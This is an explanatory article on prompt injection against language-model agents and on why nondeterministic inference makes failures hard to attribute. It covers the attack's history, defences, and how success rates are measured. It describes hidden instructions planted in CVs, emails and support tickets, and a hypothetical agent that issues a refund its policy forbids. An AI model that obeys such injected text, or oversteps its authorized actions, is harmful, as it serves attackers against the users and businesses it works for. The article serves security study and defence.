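# Prompt injection and the difficulty of attributing failures in generative AI systems

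## What is a prompt injection, and why do models follow one?

A prompt injection is text that makes a generative AI system follow instructions its user or developer did not authorize. Suppose a job applicant hides a request for approval in a CV by writing it in white text on a white background. The recruiter's software sends the CV to a language model for scoring, and the model approves the candidate. The applicant submitted a document containing a sentence that the model acted on, and did not need to break into the recruiter's computer or alter its software. He, Zhu and colleagues note in *AttriGuard* (2026) that OWASP, which ranks software security risks, has put prompt injection first on its list for language-model applications three years in a row.

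### What goes into a model

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. The context is all the text the model has available when it produces its next output. The model uses the context to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of these tokens, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again. This process repeats for each token in the reply.

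In a deployed product, the user writes only a small part of the context. The developer supplies a system prompt that describes the product's purpose and the rules it must follow, and this is followed by the conversation so far, any documents the software has fetched, and the model's own earlier output. Tags mark each piece with a role, such as system, user or tool, but the tags are also tokens in the same sequence. The software developer Simon Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), describes it all as "glued together into a sequence of tokens". The model processes a line of company policy and a line from a stranger's email with the same arithmetic, and either can raise or lower the probability of any token that follows.

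An agent is a system in which a model chooses actions, calls tools and reads their results over several steps. A tool call is a request by the model that software carry out an action: it names a function and fills in the arguments, for instance "look up order" and an order number. The software runs the function and appends the result to the context, and the model takes its next step from there. He and colleagues write this as

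$$A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t), \qquad H_t = (T_u, A_{1:t-1}, O_{1:t-1})$$

where $T_u$ is the user's task, the $A$'s are the actions so far, the $O$'s are the results that came back (observations), and $H_t$ is the context they add up to. The model, $\pi$, assigns probabilities to possible next actions given that context, and the system draws one. An attacker who plants text in a web page changes one of the $O$'s and touches nothing else. The model is the same model and the software runs as designed. Only the context is different, and so the probabilities of the next action are different too.

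### How poorly models separate instructions from data

A model could still, in principle, learn from the tags which text to obey. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) measures how far models have learned to do this. The test runs a model twice with the same task, the same data and a short probe that is itself a request. The probe appears next to the task in one run and inside the data in the other. If the model keeps instructions and data apart, its outputs should differ a great deal between the two runs. A model that joined its inputs end to end would behave identically in both and score zero.

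Comparing whole distributions of output is impractical, so the researchers look for a telltale word. In one case, the task is to judge the sentiment of a passage about a failed product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the probe is in the passage and "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question instead of analysing it. The score is calculated from the cases where the telltale word appears when the probe is among the instructions. It is the share of those cases in which the word doesn't appear when the probe is in the data. On a set of 9,160 cases, no model they tested reached high separation. Rewriting the prompts and further training either helped little or made the models less useful.

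Those models are now old, but the crow question still matters because it involves no attacker. Zverev and colleagues also describe a simulated email assistant that was told to summarize messages and never act on requests inside them. In one message, a colleague called Daniel, who was planning a team event, asked for a quick confirmation by email. Daniel was writing to a person and meant no harm, but the assistant sent the confirmation itself.

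*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers more recent evidence on why models don't reliably respect the tags. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of the role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity alone. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only from the tags' effect on that activity. The researchers then took text written like a user's request and tagged it as tool output. The text's style outweighed its tag: on average, the classifier assigned a probability of 76 to 88 percent to "user", depending on the model, and never more than 20 percent to "tool".

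How strongly a command registered as user text also predicted whether the attack succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out a private file, the command stayed the same while the wording around it varied. The attack succeeded 2 percent of the time when the command registered least as user text and 70 percent when it registered most. Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist injections mainly by recognizing attacks they have met in training, and hardly at all by tracking where text came from. This may not hold for every model, since the internal measurements cover four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters and larger ones may differ. But it would explain why a model can do well on a list of known attacks and badly against someone who rephrases them.

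### Direct, indirect, and what is not injection

In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the system. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts it in material the system will read while someone else is using it, such as a web page, an email or a tool result. The CV is an indirect injection because the recruiter uses the system and the applicant never touches it. Some cases fall in between, as when an attacker tricks people into copying text from a website and pasting it into a chatbot. The user then enters the text, but the attacker wrote it and the user is the one harmed.

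Prompt injection, as Willison (2024) defines it, requires trusted and untrusted text mixed in one context. People often use the term for jailbreaking, which means talking a model out of its provider's rules, say to get a recipe for napalm. Willison objects to this usage because a developer who takes injection to mean jailbreaking will conclude that it is an embarrassment for the model vendor, and leave an email assistant open to anyone who can send it an email. The two overlap, and Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection when the user's message impersonates a role with more authority.

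What the user has authorized can also be unclear. If a user tells an agent to complete the to-do list in a file, and an attacker can edit that file, the attacker's item becomes part of a list the user asked the agent to carry out. He and his colleagues exclude such cases from what their defence tries to stop. The exclusion is sensible, but it means that whether a sentence counts as an injection can depend on how loosely the user worded the request.

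### Where the name comes from

Preamble, an AI security company, privately reported prompt injection to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. Ten days later, the Twitter user @himbodhisattva asked whether services built on GPT-3 were open to an equivalent of SQL injection, and used the phrase "prompt-injection attack". Willison (2025), who is usually credited with the term, has pointed out that this tweet came four months before he used it.

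Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3 was asked to translate a text that contained an instruction, and it followed the instruction instead of translating it. GPT-3 still did this after he added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) named the attack on 12 September 2022, and the name caught on that month. It also explained that the attack mattered in practice because developers were building products that joined their own instructions and the user's text in one string. Within days, people were using only plain English to make a Twitter bot that promoted remote work say absurd things.

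In all of these cases the attacker was talking directly to the model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term *indirect prompt injection* for attacks that reach the model through outside text that a system fetches. It demonstrated them on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools, and on test applications built for the study on GPT-4. Bing Chat could read whatever page the user had open in the browser, and text on the page affected the model even when the user couldn't see it. The paper argued that having a model process fetched text is much like executing a stranger's code.

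### Why this is not SQL injection

The name "prompt injection" invites a comparison with SQL injection, which suggests a similar defense. SQL is a language for querying databases. A carelessly written program builds its query by pasting a visitor's input into the middle of a command, so a visitor who types fragments of SQL where a name should go can make the database run them. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterized query, in which the program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's input separately. The database settles the structure of the command without the input and treats whatever fills the blank as a value, so the protection doesn't depend on guessing what attackers will type.

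Willison at first hoped for the same separation in prompts, with one slot for instructions and another for data. By April 2023 he had added a note to his post saying that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current language model architectures. One model already had separate slots for instruction and input, but injections in the input still worked. In a 2022 follow-up, *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, he had quoted a fellow engineer's explanation that the old fixes work because SQL injection is a mistake in syntax, and that plain language has no syntax to correct.

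In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it leads experienced security people to expect a fix. A database engine handles commands and values differently, so a fix for SQL injection can enforce that difference. A language model only predicts the next token, whether the text before it is an instruction or data. Defenses include detecting attacks, training models to prefer the developer's instructions, and marking which text is data, but he argues that these all try to add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't contain. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection in the way that parameterized queries mitigated SQL injection.

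David C proposes a different comparison, the confused deputy. This is a program that someone with fewer privileges uses to do what he isn't allowed to do himself. For example, a backup service may be able to read every file on a machine. A user who isn't allowed to open the payroll file asks the service to copy it into a folder he can read, and the service does so because it checks its own permissions instead of his. Making the service check the user's permissions fixes the problem. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because he sees no such fix for a model. Anyone who can get text into its context can try to use its privileges. Developers can still reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does, but if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

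The strength of this argument depends on whether a defence must be guaranteed to work or only needs to work most of the time. It is hard to dispute that the architecture has no built-in boundary, though models are plainly more likely to obey some instructions than others. Any boundary they have is learned, so it holds only with some probability, and an attacker gets to choose the input.

### What training and design can still do

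Developers have been pushing that probability down. The main method is to train a model on an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of the roles in its context. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, writing from OpenAI, use the order system, developer, user, tool. The rule is to start from the constraints of the highest role and add each lower role's constraints only if some response could satisfy them along with everything already in force. Otherwise the model should ignore the lower instruction. (Read literally, this lets an instruction in a tool result stand whenever nothing above it conflicts, so a good deal rides on the developer having forbidden the right things.)

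The developer trained GPT-5-Mini against a second model that repeatedly wrote lower-ranking messages to make it break the rule, while a short program checked each reply. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, it rose from 63.8 to 88.2 percent. The quality of ordinary chat fell slightly. The gains held on attacks the model had not trained on, which is some evidence against the view that training teaches only known tricks. In the developer's own evaluation, roughly one in eight adaptive attacks still succeeded. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several recent evaluations in which this kind of control proved brittle in commercial models.

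This kind of training also makes correct labelling more important. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained to trust privileged tags will give more weight to any text inside them, including a stranger's text that software has put under the wrong tag. This is compatible with what Ye and colleagues found, since tags can influence a model even if style can outweigh them.

The other approach limits what a confused model can do, without trying to make the model harder to confuse. CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, has the system plan its steps before it sees any outside text, so that text arriving later can't add a step. In tests by He and colleagues, no attack got past it, but useful work fell by about 20 percent and token use rose to about five times as much. He and colleagues were presenting a rival defence, so those two figures may need independent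 confirmation. The loss of usefulness isn't surprising, since an agent often has to read an email to find out what needs doing. David C also puts most weight on safeguards outside the model that constrain its actions.

### A refund that policy forbids

Suppose a shop uses an agent for customer support, and the system prompt says that the shop gives refunds only within 30 days of purchase. An employee asks the agent to deal with a new ticket, and the agent fetches it with a tool call. The ticket is from a customer who wants a refund for a leaking kettle. It also contains a sentence below the complaint, hidden on the employee's screen, that tells the system to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order and finds that the purchase was 70 days ago, but it issues the refund anyway.

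This is an indirect injection, because the text reached the model through a tool result and the employee did not type it. It is also hard to block. The shop gave the agent a refund tool because refunds are part of its job, and the forbidden refund is an ordinary call to that tool for the wrong order. He et al. call this kind of attack data-flow based, meaning that it needs only the tools the task already uses. They consider such attacks generally harder to defend against, because removing the tool would also stop the legitimate work.

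The refund followed an instruction to issue one, but that isn't enough to establish that the message caused it. The agent might sometimes make this mistake with no hidden sentence in the ticket, just as the email assistant wrote back to Daniel. It might also have refused on another run of the same ticket, even with the hidden sentence in place. It may have misread the purchase date in the order record. And the visible complaint was also a request for money back, so the message could have caused the refund even if the hidden sentence had no effect.

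## Why does the same input give different outputs?

A second run of the kettle ticket could end differently because of nondeterminism, which means that identical requests can produce different outputs. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the system chooses tokens at random. Some comes from arithmetic, which can yield slightly different probabilities for the same context between runs. Sometimes the input only looks the same, because the agent reads a web page, a database or a clock that has changed since the first run. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that people often confuse these sources. An investigator has to distinguish them because a remedy for one leaves the others in place.

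### Sampling

A model's calculation ends with a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, a setting outside the model. A low temperature stretches the gaps between scores, so the top token takes most of the probability. A high temperature shrinks the gaps and gives unlikely tokens more of a chance.

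Suppose the support agent has read the order record, and its next token will determine what it does about the kettle. Assume that the ticket contains no hidden sentence and, to keep the calculation short, that there are only three candidate tokens, with invented scores.

| Next token | Score | Probability at $T = 1$ | Probability at $T = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| refuse | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| ask | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
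| refund | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

The scores are the same in both columns, but the agent issues the forbidden refund on about 9 runs in 100 at temperature 1 and on fewer than 2 in 100 at temperature 0.5. An injection works by changing the scores. If the hidden sentence raised the score for "refund" from 0 to 2, level with "refuse", the agent would choose each on about 42 percent of runs at temperature 1. The injection would then succeed on some runs and fail on others with the same ticket.

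Software makes the choice by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and looking up where it falls. In the table's first column of probabilities, anything below 0.665 means "refuse", anything from there to 0.910 means "ask", and anything higher means "refund". A draw of 0.95 produces a refund at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the boundaries are different, and the same draw produces a question to the customer.

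Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. In top-p sampling, software keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a chosen value $p$, then rescales the probabilities of those tokens. With $p$ at 0.9 and temperature at 1, "refuse" and "ask" add up to 0.91, so the refund can't happen unless something raises its score. Someone who knew the temperature but not $p$ would put the chance of an unprompted refund at 9 percent when it was zero.

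These draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that computes a long sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence. Hydari and Iqbal show why this can make sampling repeatable. If two copies of a model have the same context, probabilities and draw, they pick the same token. Their contexts then still match at the next token, and so on to the end of the text. The tutorial includes a script that loads GPT-2 twice on an ordinary processor with one seed, and the two copies should write identical text.

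The proof relies on equal contexts always giving equal probabilities. On a shared server they may not.

### Why the order of a sum matters

At temperature zero, the formula would divide by zero, so software instead picks the top-scoring token every time. This removes the random draw, so the same prompt should give the same text. On hosted services it often doesn't, and the explanation starts with how computers add numbers.

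Computers store the numbers inside a model in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4, whose exact total is 1012. If it works from left to right, 1000 plus 4 is 1004, which rounds to 1000. The same happens with the other two 4s, so the answer is 1000. If it adds in pairs, the first pair again rounds to 1000, but the second gives 8, and the total of 1008 rounds to 1010. Real hardware keeps more digits, so the errors are smaller, but they still depend on the order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, September 2025) takes eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, adds them in 10,000 random orders, and gets 102 different answers.

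Most of a model's work consists of long sums, which small programs called kernels carry out on a graphics processor (GPU). To keep the hardware busy, a server handles many users' requests together in a batch, which changes from token to token as requests arrive and finish. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) shows how this affects a sum of four numbers belonging to one request. If the request is alone, the kernel splits the sum across two processing units so that neither is idle, and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. With four requests in the batch, there is enough work to keep both units busy without splitting sums, so each unit takes whole requests and adds $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ in order. In the three-digit example, the first method gives 1010 and the second gives 1000. The number of other requests in the batch can therefore change the last digits of a request's scores, even though no information passes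 between users.

Engineers had usually blamed concurrency. A GPU does thousands of calculations at once, and if it added each result to the total as it arrived, the order would depend on which unit finished first. Horace He tested the idea by multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, and every result was identical to the last bit. GPUs do have an operation that adds in order of arrival, but the calculation that turns a context into scores typically doesn't use it, because kernels combine their partial sums in a fixed order. Willison (2025) wrote that he too had believed the concurrency explanation but found the rebuttal convincing.

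On this account, the server as a whole is deterministic, so identical sets of requests would give identical outputs. But a user sends only one of those requests and cannot see or control the others. Outputs would vary in the same way on other kinds of processor, because the variation comes from the server's load.

Servers often store their work on the opening of a prompt, such as the system prompt a support agent uses for every ticket, and reuse it for later requests that begin the same way. Like batching, this can change how a sum is grouped. Horace He gives the example of a kernel that handles tokens in blocks of 32. A text of 128 tokens fills four blocks. If 80 of those tokens are already stored and the kernel handles them separately, they take up three blocks and the remaining 48 take up two, so there are five partial sums to combine instead of four. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026)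 reports that reusing stored work could by itself change the answer, even when requests were sent alone, one after another, so that no batch could vary.

### How one token changes the rest

A change in the last digits of a token's score usually has no effect, because the top token leads by a wide margin. But when the top two tokens are almost tied, the change can reverse their order, and the model then generates the rest of its output from different text.

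Horace He measured how often this happens with a large open model, Qwen3-235B. He sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and collected 1,000 tokens each time. He got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When he switched to kernels that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 texts were the same.

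Both versions of the birthplace are correct, and the experiment covers only one prompt to one model, so it doesn't show how often the same effect would change a decision. The split of 992 to 8 depended on the batches the server happened to run. At temperature zero, the model's probabilities affect how often each text appears only by determining which tokens are nearly tied. A failure that appears in 8 out of 1,000 runs on a quiet test server may therefore be more or less common on a busy one.

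Other measurements suggest that near-ties are rare but hard to avoid in a long text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that across thousands of fixed-seed requests to OpenAI's service, divergences were sparse and concentrated at a few token positions. The consequences can still be large. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier finding that task scores differed by up to 70 percent between the best and worst of repeated, nominally deterministic runs of hosted models.

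### The price of repeatability

Horace He got his 1,000 identical texts by using batch-invariant kernels, which add a request's numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. These kernels are slower because the fastest way to divide the work depends on how much there is. In his test on one GPU with a small model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary software and 55 seconds with a first deterministic version. Better code for one of the operations reduced that to 42 seconds.

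He built this on vLLM, an open-source program for running models on one's own hardware. Developers of a similar program, SGLang, adapted the kernels within weeks, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 percent. In one of their tests, 50 trials of a prompt produced 18 different outputs in normal mode and a single output in deterministic mode. *Same Request, Different Answer* notes that LMSYS ran its speed tests with the storage of prompt openings turned off, so the results don't show how much determinism slows a server that relies on that storage.

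The slowdown appears to be greater with larger models. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels cut the number of tokens a server produced per second by up to 74 percent. (In the same terms, going from 26 seconds to 42 is a loss of 38 percent.) Their alternative keeps the fast kernels and fixes the batch size, filling empty places with dummy entries while the model writes its reply. The server processes each incoming prompt separately. Producing one token for each of 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary software, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with padding. The designers measured their own system, but their results suggest that repeatability need not slow servers as much as it first did.

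According to *LLM-42* (2026), if one request in a shared server's batch needs a deterministic answer, the whole batch has to use slower kernels. In the paper's test, this cut the server's output by 56 percent. The paper suggests that this may be why companies largely keep deterministic operation for debugging and verification, and LMSYS also recommends it mainly for those purposes. So when an agent does something harmful in production, it was probably running on a server that can't repeat the calculation exactly.

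### Where deterministic modes exist

People who run open models can now switch on a deterministic mode. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still described the feature as beta in late 2026. It works on recent Nvidia chips and some AMD and Intel chips, and the developers have checked it with models including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen3, Llama 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. A separate edition of vLLM for Ascend processors has the same feature, which vLLM-Ascend's *Batch Invariance* also labels as beta. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists three interchangeable pieces of attention software that support its mode, one of which can't reuse stored prompt openings while the mode is on.

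Both vLLM and SGLang can also repeat a run at temperatures above zero if the user supplies a seed. On a shared server, a request can move to a different place in the batch between one token and the next, so an ordinary random number generator may give it a different random number. SGLang's developers therefore replaced the usual sampling function with one that computes the randomness directly from the seed.

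Even these modes ensure identical output only under certain conditions. Zhao and colleagues guarantee that the same prompt and seed give the same text whatever other requests are running, provided that the hardware, software versions, number format and division of the model across GPUs stay the same. That guarantee does not cover an investigator who reruns a case on a newer GPU.

Customers of hosted services have fewer ways to make outputs repeatable, and perhaps fewer than they once had. OpenAI's 2023 guide *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* promises only a best effort to return the same result for the same seed. Each response includes a fingerprint identifying the server configuration, which may change a few times a year. Even when the seed, settings and fingerprint all match, outputs are only "mostly" identical. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* gives a similar warning about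 the OpenAI models it hosts. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that OpenAI has marked the seed as deprecated in its older interface and left it out of the newer one. Temperature zero isn't always available either. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature or top-p value a developer sends.

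A seed on such a service fixes the random draws but not the boundaries between outputs. In the kettle example, the boundary between "ask" and "refund" was at 0.910. Suppose the seed produces a draw of 0.9099, and the agent asks a question. If the server is busier during the replay and rounding moves the boundary down to 0.9098, the same draw produces a refund. Temperature zero removes the draw, but rounding can still change the output when the top two options are nearly tied. Mahale (2026) argues in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that the limit on faithful replay is batch invariance in the serving software, not control of the seed. This limit affects any method that compares two runs under the same random draws.

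### When the surroundings have changed

A perfectly deterministic server would still give a different answer to a different context, and an agent assembles much of its context afresh on every run. Hydari and Iqbal write the result that comes back from an action as

$$O_r = \mathcal{E}(A_r; E_r)$$

where $A_r$ is the agent's action at step $r$, and $E_r$ is the state of everything outside the agent at that moment, such as databases, web pages, files and the clock. An agent can repeat an action exactly and get a different result because $E_r$ has moved on.

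If the shop reruns the kettle ticket the next morning, the agent looks up the order and finds that the customer has already had a refund, because the first run issued it. The agent will probably refuse, but that refusal is weak evidence of what it would have done the day before. Time alone can change the result. A purchase that was 29 days old on the first run is outside the 30-day limit two days later, so a correct refund looks like a violation on the second run. Search results also change between runs, as does the agent's memory of past conversations if it keeps one.

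Some of these changes happen inside the provider's own software. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that developers could give its agents optional periodic reminders of the current time. It also announced that compaction, which replaces earlier material in a long context with something shorter, would now run in the background by default, though developers can turn this off. If compaction runs while the agent is working, the exact context the model receives at a given step may depend on how quickly the compaction finished.

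Providers also change their models and eventually withdraw them. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists a shutdown date of 30 November 2026 for its Agent Builder and 1 December 2026 for several image models. After such a date, nobody outside the company can rerun a case on the original system. Using another copy of the same open model doesn't fully solve the problem, because the software around it also affects the results. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

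### Many steps, many chances to differ

A different token often changes only the phrasing of a chatbot's reply, but in an agent it may change which tool is called. Hydari and Iqbal compare two short outputs from a support agent, one that looks up an order and one that passes the case to a human. The outputs differ by only a few tokens, but they leave the agent with different results to work from. In another of their examples, an agent writes a database query that on one run selects customers whose status is "active", and on another selects those whose status is "active" or "pending". Both queries look reasonable, but everything the agent calculates afterwards will differ.

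Small chances of a departure add up over a long task. If each step of a replay independently has a 2 percent chance of departing from the original in a way that changes the action, the chance of getting through $n$ steps without a departure is $0.98^n$, which is 82 percent for 10 steps and 55 percent for 30. The 2 percent is invented, and real steps aren't independent, because an agent that departs at one step is likely to see different material at the next. Some departures also correct themselves. For example, an agent may look up the customer before the order on one run and after it on another, but have both records in the end.

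An agent can take different steps on different runs, even with the same input. On one run, it checks the order first, so its context shows that the purchase was 70 days ago when it considers a refund. On another, it goes straight from the ticket to the refund tool. The hidden sentence is the same both times, but the model has different evidence in its context. Freezing the tool results for a replay helps only while the agent makes the same calls as in the original run, because there is no recorded result for a new call.

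An agent can make the same mistake every time, so setting the temperature to zero wouldn't settle whether it is safe. On an ordinary hosted service, the same ticket can lead to either a refund or a refusal. If the shop reruns the ticket there and the agent refuses, that doesn't show that the original refund was a fluke or that the hidden sentence had nothing to do with it.

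## How often does the same injection work?

In the invented figures for the kettle ticket, the hidden sentence raised the chance of a refund from 9 percent to about 42 percent. A tester who ran that ticket once would probably see no refund and might conclude that the agent had resisted the attack.

### One message, several tries

In *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection*, written for the security firm NCC Group, Selvi (2024) warned security testers about this mistake. He pointed out that a tester can learn something from one failed SQL injection attempt because databases are deterministic. Selvi gave a model a system prompt and then a user message that tried to make it answer "Secure" whatever the correct answer was. The model first answered "Insecure", but the attack eventually succeeded when he repeated the same message. He didn't report the number of attempts, so the demonstration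 shows that the result can vary, but not how often.

Selvi also described the opposite error. A model may invent a list of its previous instructions, and a tester who mistakes the list for the real system prompt will record a false success. He recommended sending each attack several times, with or without small changes, and then verifying any apparent success.

In a March 2025 contest, more than 800 people made nearly 330,000 prompt injection attempts on systems set up by the security company Pangea. About one in ten attempts got past basic guardrails, according to BetaNews' *GenAI vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* (2025). That figure averages over attackers of very different skill and three levels of difficulty, so it isn't the success rate of any particular injection.

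### Attempts and test cases

People use "attack success rate" for two different quantities. The per-attempt rate is the share of all attempts that succeed. The per-case rate is the share of test cases in which at least one attempt succeeds, where a test case is a fixed situation with a goal for the attacker, such as getting the support agent to refund an ineligible order. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, define the per-case rate for $n$ cases and up to $K$ attempts on each. In slightly simplified notation, it is

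$$\mathrm{ASR}_K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{some attempt } t \le K \text{ on case } i \text{ succeeds}]$$

where the bold 1 counts one for a case that the attacker breaks and zero for a case that holds.

The two rates can differ widely for the same events. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou describes a public competition against 50 agents with an attack success rate of 100 percent, and also reports one policy violation for every 25 chats, or 4 percent. Both figures can be true if attackers broke every target after many failed chats.

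Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has a more recent example. Gray Swan is a company that tests AI models and pays members of the public to attack them. In its challenge of November 2026, participants sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8 percent of these broke a model. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants ever managed it, which is 26 percent. Across models, the per-attempt rate ran from 0.3 to 11.4 percent. (Gray Swan's challenges collect jailbreaks as well as injections, so these aren't rates for injection alone.)

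### What more attempts do

If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of $k$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is 5 percent and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40 percent after 10 attempts and 99.4 percent after 100. A defence that stops 19 attacks in 20 therefore gives little protection against someone who can try a hundred times.

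Putting a published average into this formula can give a badly wrong result. Suppose the average is again 5 percent, but half the test cases have a 10 percent chance per attempt and the other half have none. After 10 attempts, the attacker has broken 65 percent of the vulnerable cases, which is 33 percent of all cases, while the formula gives 40 percent. After 100 attempts, he has broken practically all of the vulnerable cases. That is 50 percent of all cases, the most he can ever break, while the formula gives 99.4 percent.

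The average success rate gives the right expected number of successful attempts. If it is 5%, an attacker who makes 10 attempts on each of 100 cases should expect 50 successes, whether or not the cases are equally easy to break. When the cases are unequal, more of those successes fall on cases the attacker has already broken. Applying the formula to an average can therefore overstate the share of broken cases but can't understate it, as long as the attempts on each case are independent.

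Published results for Anthropic's Claude models fall short of the formula's predictions in this way. In the table below, the figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for the two newer models from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last column applies the formula to the one-attempt rate.

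| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The natural explanation is that some cases are more vulnerable than others. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had a 7.5 percent chance of success in 63 percent of cases and no chance in the rest, the expected success rates would be 4.7 percent after one attempt, 34 percent after ten and 63 percent after 100, very close to the measured rates. Other mixtures would fit too. In a case with a 0.1 percent chance per attempt, all 100 attempts would fail about nine times in ten, so a test of that length can hardly distinguish it from a case where the injection never works.

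The attempts may also not be independent. On a fully deterministic system, sending the same text a hundred times in the same context counts as one attempt. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts, and Nguyen and colleagues caution that the formula need not describe such adaptive attacks. An attacker who keeps rewording one idea may do worse. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a comparison of two automated attack tools. One found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained the model on each collection, then tried new attacks on 40 cases known to be weak. The version trained on the larger collection failed in 19 cases at worst, and the other in 11. The researchers attribute this to the tools reusing the same few tricks in new words. The test is small,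 but the pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups.

### Measured rates in 2026

Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, had the lowest attack success rates in a comparison in its system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. The attacker succeeded 0.2 percent of the time with one attempt and 2.0 percent within 15. Schneier on Security quotes rates within 15 attempts of 2.6 percent for Claude Mythos 5, 16.5 percent for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, tools and graphical interfaces, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

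TechFeed reports that Anthropic developed this benchmark with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had scored nearly perfectly. The fall from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Opus 5 looks like real progress because both figures come from the same test. The much larger fall since Opus 4.5 reflects both a better model and a different test.

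By December 2026, other developers had caught up. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives Gray Swan's failure rates within 15 attacks as 2.3 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download, failed 94.3 percent of the time. Gray Swan's changelog refers to version 2.0 of the injection benchmark, so Argon's 2.3 percent may not be comparable with the 2.0 percent that Opus 5 scored in July.

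The tracker's 15 attempts are also 15 different attacks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. A company choosing a model may well want to know how well it resists a variety of attacks. But an investigator with one ticket and one hidden sentence needs to know the chance that this sentence works in this context, which could be far above or below the average over other attacks.

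The success rate of attacks on a single model can vary greatly with the setting and the safeguards. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without safeguards, but that the success rate of attacks through a graphical interface reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered that to 57.1 percent. VentureBeat also reports that single attempts by an adaptive attacker succeeded 7.03 percent of the time against the later Opus 4.8 in coding, or 2.09 percent with safeguards. A stronger attacker seems a more plausible reason for the higher coding figure than a less secure model.

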